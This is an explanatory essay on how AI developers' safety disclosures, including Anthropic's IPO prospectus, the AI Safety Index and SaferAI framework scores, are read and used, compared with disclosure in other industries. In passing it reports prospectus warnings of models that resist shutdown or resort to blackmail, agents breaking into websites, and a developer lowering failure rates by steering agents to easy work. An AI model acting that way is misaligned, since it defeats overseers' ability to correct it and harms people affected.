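The US government's strongest action over a model's release was to order Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. The Commerce Department issued the order within days of the model's release in June, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic had earlier published results showing that another model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Those results may well have influenced the order, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. The department lifted its restrictions on two Anthropic models at the end of June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται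 στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.

### Investors and Anthropic's prospectus

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish a prospectus describing the risks to its business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the warnings include models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. The risk section fills 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. The equivalent section from SpaceX, a competitor, fills 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

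A long prospectus is weak evidence of candour, because investors can sue a company for omitting a material risk, which gives its lawyers good reason to include everything. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thought Anthropic's prospectus played down the dangers of AI. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones, and understates how much Anthropic would give up for safety.

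Some passages are specific enough for an investor or regulator to follow up. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic described a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's coding tool against roughly 30 targets in 2025, with a few successful intrusions. Anthropic also admitted that how well it verifies customers depends on how they get access to its models. A warning that models may behave in unintended ways is less useful because it would be true of any developer.

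The share price offers little evidence that investors used any of this. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective buyers valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, days after the press had reported the warnings in a draft prospectus. Their estimates fell to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion after a briefing on the company's finances, and to between $1.2 and $1.3 trillion after a sharp fall in technology shares. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares at $83. That was above its target range of $70 to $78, and the shares closed 17% higher on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

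Each downward revision followed financial news. But Anthropic had been warning of these dangers for years, so investors had probably taken them into account long before the prospectus appeared. In that case, the lack of a price reaction to the prospectus's warnings doesn't show whether the warnings mattered.

A share price also leaves out most of the harm other people would suffer, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues for a second prospectus on the risks to everyone else.

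Investors have reason to care about failures that cost the company money. Trevor Noren, an analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), wanted to know how misbehaving models would affect AI companies' ability to grow. That same week, OpenAI held back a model after poor results in safety tests, so a bad result can delay revenue. Analysts already ask for precise figures on other subjects. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, one wanted to know how much of Anthropic's computing capacity for 2027 and 2028 was under contract and how much was under construction. An equally precise safety question would be how many weeks of training or sales the company lost to incidents in the past year.

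Shareholders can also propose that a company publish more. In 2024, a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI failed with 37.5% of the votes at its annual meeting. Outside shareholders have even less power at Anthropic, where a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June and is expected to list in 2027 at the earliest, so investors have no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's.

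### Insurers and customers

In theory, an insurer could offer a developer a discount for good monitoring, much as home insurers do for alarms. There is no evidence that any insurer prices cover using published AI safety metrics. IBTimes Australia reports that Anthropic told investors the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover, and insurers that use them don't need to measure the risk they exclude.

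Customers have a more immediate use for the figures because they must decide whether to let an agent read email, change code or make payments. However, the most prominent case of a customer leaving a developer in 2026 did not involve a safety metric. Fortune (2026) reports that the US Department of War said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use.

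The reports play a modest role in federal purchasing. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies buying language models to ask vendors for materials that include a model, system or data card. The aim was to ensure political neutrality rather than safety, but agencies that receive a system card can also read its safety results.

Large customers may rely on evidence the public never sees. Two customers accounted for nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, and a customer that size can run its own tests or negotiate access to private results. Smaller businesses depend more on public reports or summaries of them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) told these businesses that the index's grades raise questions about vendors' governance but do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

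### How the AI Safety Index produces a grade

Researchers have made the fullest use of the reports. METR's catalogue of incidents and Zhu's study of silent revisions both came from developers' own documents. Researchers also turn disclosures into scores for people who won't read hundreds of pages. The Future of Life Institute does this for nine companies, in five steps:

1. Staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment (6 indicators), current harms (9), safety frameworks (4), existential safety (4), governance and accountability (4), and information sharing (10). The Summer 2026 edition uses evidence up to 3 June.
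2. They send each company a 35-question survey to fill gaps in the public record. Five of the nine companies answered this time.
3. They arrange the evidence in grading sheets and give these to a panel of seven outside experts.
4. Each expert awards letter grades in the domains they know best, judging companies against fixed standards and not against each other. The experts decide for themselves how much weight each indicator deserves.
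5. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the experts' grades in each domain, and then averages the six domains.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, which the Institute graded as a C+, although on its scale that score is much closer to a B- (2.7) than a C+ (2.3). The Institute evidently rounds down in its table, where OpenAI's 2.28 is a C, but the accompanying text lists the same score as a C+. If the Institute rounded every score to the nearest grade, Anthropic would have a B- and only Mistral would fail, instead of Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI. The widely reported finding that nobody scored above a C+ therefore depends on rounding down. The numerical scores are better to quote than the letters, but they don't show how much the panel disagreed, because the Institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential.

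### How SaferAI scores safety frameworks

SaferAI, an AI risk-management non-profit, scores only what companies promise in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. They took the criteria from the risk-management framework of Campos and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the scoring study.

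One criterion, for example, is whether the company defines, at least in words, the maximum risk it will accept in each area. A framework that never mentions this scores 0%, one that barely acknowledges it 10%, a partial treatment 25%, a moderate one 50%, and a thorough one 75% or more. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". For each judgement, the researchers publish the relevant quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company or an outsider can dispute any single score.

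The criteria fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Stelling and colleagues take a weighted average within each group, then average the four group scores equally. Anthropic's group scores were 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%, for an overall score of 34%.

The median company scored 18%. A framework that combined the best existing answer to each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. A perfect score represents an ideal drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24%.

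### Where the two rankings differ

| Company | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, frameworks | SaferAI, frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 21% |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Not scored |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Not scored |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Not scored |
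| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not scored |

Of the five companies on both lists, only Google DeepMind and Meta change places. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta makes more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on discretionary language. The Institute also considers research, testing and governance, where Google DeepMind does better.

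The one-point gap between Meta and Google DeepMind is too small to support a ranking. Google DeepMind scores higher on risk treatment, 27% to 20%, and lower in the other three groups. If SaferAI gave risk treatment a third of the total weight instead of a quarter, and split the rest equally among the other groups, Google DeepMind would move slightly ahead.

The agreement on the other companies is also less reassuring because the Institute's panel used SaferAI's indicators and underlying evidence when it graded frameworks, although it chose its own grades. The two projects also scored different documents. SaferAI assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, while the Institute's evidence included version 3, in which Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development. The panel criticised that change, which SaferAI's 34% doesn't reflect.

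### Whether the scores reward safety or disclosure

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's scores measure whether a company's framework contains a commitment, not whether the company keeps it or whether the process works. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite promising in its framework to share evaluation results. A company at the median could triple its score by adopting other companies' wording without changing what its staff do.

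The AI Safety Index covers benchmark results and real-world harm as well as documents. xAI failed the current-harms domain partly because people had used Grok to create sexual images of minors. Information sharing makes up only a sixth of the overall score. Averaging the published letter grades for the other five domains changes the company ranking only by swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

But disclosure also affects the other domains, because experts can't give credit for tests they never hear about. In the current-harms domain, which comes closest to measuring outcomes, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- and Meta a D-. Meta still finished well ahead of them overall, largely because it had published a framework and more about its testing. Meta's testing may be better, or the Chinese companies may do more than they disclose. The Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency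 from poor practice.

The five companies that answered the survey are also the top five in the index. Answering may have raised their scores, but companies with more to report also have more reason to answer. Still, a low grade works better as a reason to ask the company questions than as a measurement of danger.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models avoids the ambiguity by presenting its Foundation Model Transparency Index as a measure of transparency only. The index scores companies on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, computing power and usage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

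Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators more demanding and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The averages therefore don't measure how much more secretive any company became. IBM had the highest score, 95, but it doesn't train models at the frontier, so we can learn little from its openness about how anyone manages the most dangerous capabilities.

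### Whether disclosure changes conduct

There is some evidence that scoring AI companies makes them disclose more. All eight developers that appeared in both the 2023 and 2024 editions of the transparency index improved their scores, by 19 points on average. But in 2024 the researchers also began asking developers to submit their own reports, so part of the improvement may reflect easier access to information that already existed. There is much weaker evidence that scores make companies act more safely. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, even though it had been publishing grades for more than a year.

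Older industries offer better evidence. A 2010 US law required publicly traded mining companies to include their safety records in their financial reports. The records were already on a government website, so the law only made them more prominent. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) compared these companies' mines with other mines and found that safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% relative to the others, while labour productivity fell by about 1%. This suggests that putting safety figures where investors already look can change conduct, even if the figures were already public. The result may not carry over to AI, because regulators already had inspectors in the mines and injuries are much easier to count than an AI agent's misbehaviour.

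Disclosure can also lead to worse outcomes. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for individual heart surgeons and hospitals. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that providers responded partly by operating on healthier patients, and that outcomes for sicker patients got worse. The states had adjusted the rates for how ill patients were, but doctors could see risks that the adjustment left out. An AI developer could similarly lower its failure rate by steering its agents towards easy work.

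Researchers can easily credit disclosure with an improvement it didn't cause, as happened with restaurant hygiene grades, long a favourite example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display their grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) estimated that this cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues (2019) used better data and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began. Admissions then also fell in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, so the apparent benefit was mostly due to the outbreak ending.

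### California's disengagement reports

When a regulator publishes convenient numbers, people can use them to rank companies, as happened with California's rules for testing self-driving cars. Companies had to report each year how far their cars drove with a test driver on board, and how often the driver took over or the software handed back control. Journalists divided the miles by the number of these disengagements and ranked the companies by the result.

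In the 2019 figures, the Chinese company Baidu had about 18,000 miles per disengagement and Waymo had about 13,200, and some news coverage declared Baidu the leader. Baidu's figure came from only six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo had driven 13 times as far. If disengagements occur independently, Baidu's 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement, which includes Waymo's figure. The companies also drove on different roads and told their drivers to intervene in different circumstances.

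Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors, did even better in 2022, with nearly 96,000 miles per disengagement. In October 2023, one of its cars struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The disengagement figure covered cars with a test driver, and this car had none. The figure also did not measure how honestly Cruise would report a crash.

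A sudden rise in the statistic at one company could have given the regulator a reason to ask questions. The mistake was using it to compare companies, and readers could easily do the same with AI developers' counts of blocked actions.

### Warnings that attract investment

Reports can also have effects that their authors didn't want. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. METR publishes it to help people prepare for dangerous capabilities, but in January 2026 two partners at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm, cited the trend as a reason to invest, calling agents' performance the "one exponential curve to bet on".

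Nobody knows how much investment the chart caused. Sequoia's partners can try the products and see the sales figures, so they might have reached the same view without the chart. But the example shows that evidence of danger can also be evidence of commercial value. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) mentions critics who accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing how dangerous they are.

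Withholding capability results would be a poor solution, because developers and their investors would still have them while the public and most governments would not. Publishing them alongside safeguard results would help a little. Researchers can also choose measures with less promotional value, such as how easily people can monitor a model, which would give developers a reason to make models easier to monitor, not just more capable.

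### The penalty for candour

A developer that looks hard for incidents and publishes them gives critics more to quote than one that does neither. METR's catalogue, drawn mostly from Anthropic's system cards, is one example, and the count of incidents in California's lawsuit may be another. Speaking openly about danger may also hurt a developer. According to Newsbeast, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public positions on safety and regulation could lead to selective enforcement or worse treatment in government purchasing.

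However, developers seem to score better on the scorecards when they are open. Anthropic publishes more than most and ranks first in the AI Safety Index, and the Institute's panel credited Alibaba Cloud for being relatively open about its models' misaligned tendencies. The penalty for openness so far appears to come mainly from lawsuits, politics and news coverage.

Economic theory suggests that staying silent should hurt a developer too. Suppose four developers have 10, 20, 30 and 40 incidents per million runs, and readers know these figures but not which developer has which. If everyone stays silent, readers assume the average, 25, for each. The developers with 10 and 20 gain by publishing. Readers then assume an average of 35 for the other two, so the developer with 30 publishes as well, and only the developer with 40 stays silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument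 in 1981.

It depends on assumptions that often fail for AI. Readers must be able to trust the published rates and must know that a silent company has a figure it is withholding. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a company can stay silent without looking guilty if it might have no information to disclose, which is true of a developer that barely monitors its agents. Readers also have to notice silence, which is much less newsworthy than an agent breaking into a website.

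A scorecard that marks companies down for silence gives them some incentive to publish, but rewarding disclosure also makes it a weaker measure of safety. The scorecard would serve both purposes better if it graded how much a company reveals separately from how well its systems behave.

Common reporting formats would help too. If every developer reported the same basic figures, defined in the same way, readers could at least see which companies had looked harder for problems. A US federal health agency already publishes Common Formats for describing medical errors, near misses and unsafe conditions, so that reports from different hospitals are comparable.

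Legal protection for early reporting can complement these formats. Under a 2005 US law, the reports that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations are confidential, and courts generally can't use them as evidence. The protection doesn't cover ordinary medical records, so a patient harmed by an error can still use theirs to sue. A similar law for AI developers could protect their analysis of a near miss but not the agent's original logs. This would make candid reporting less risky, but the law would also need to require a minimum level of monitoring, because protection alone wouldn't make a developer look for incidents.
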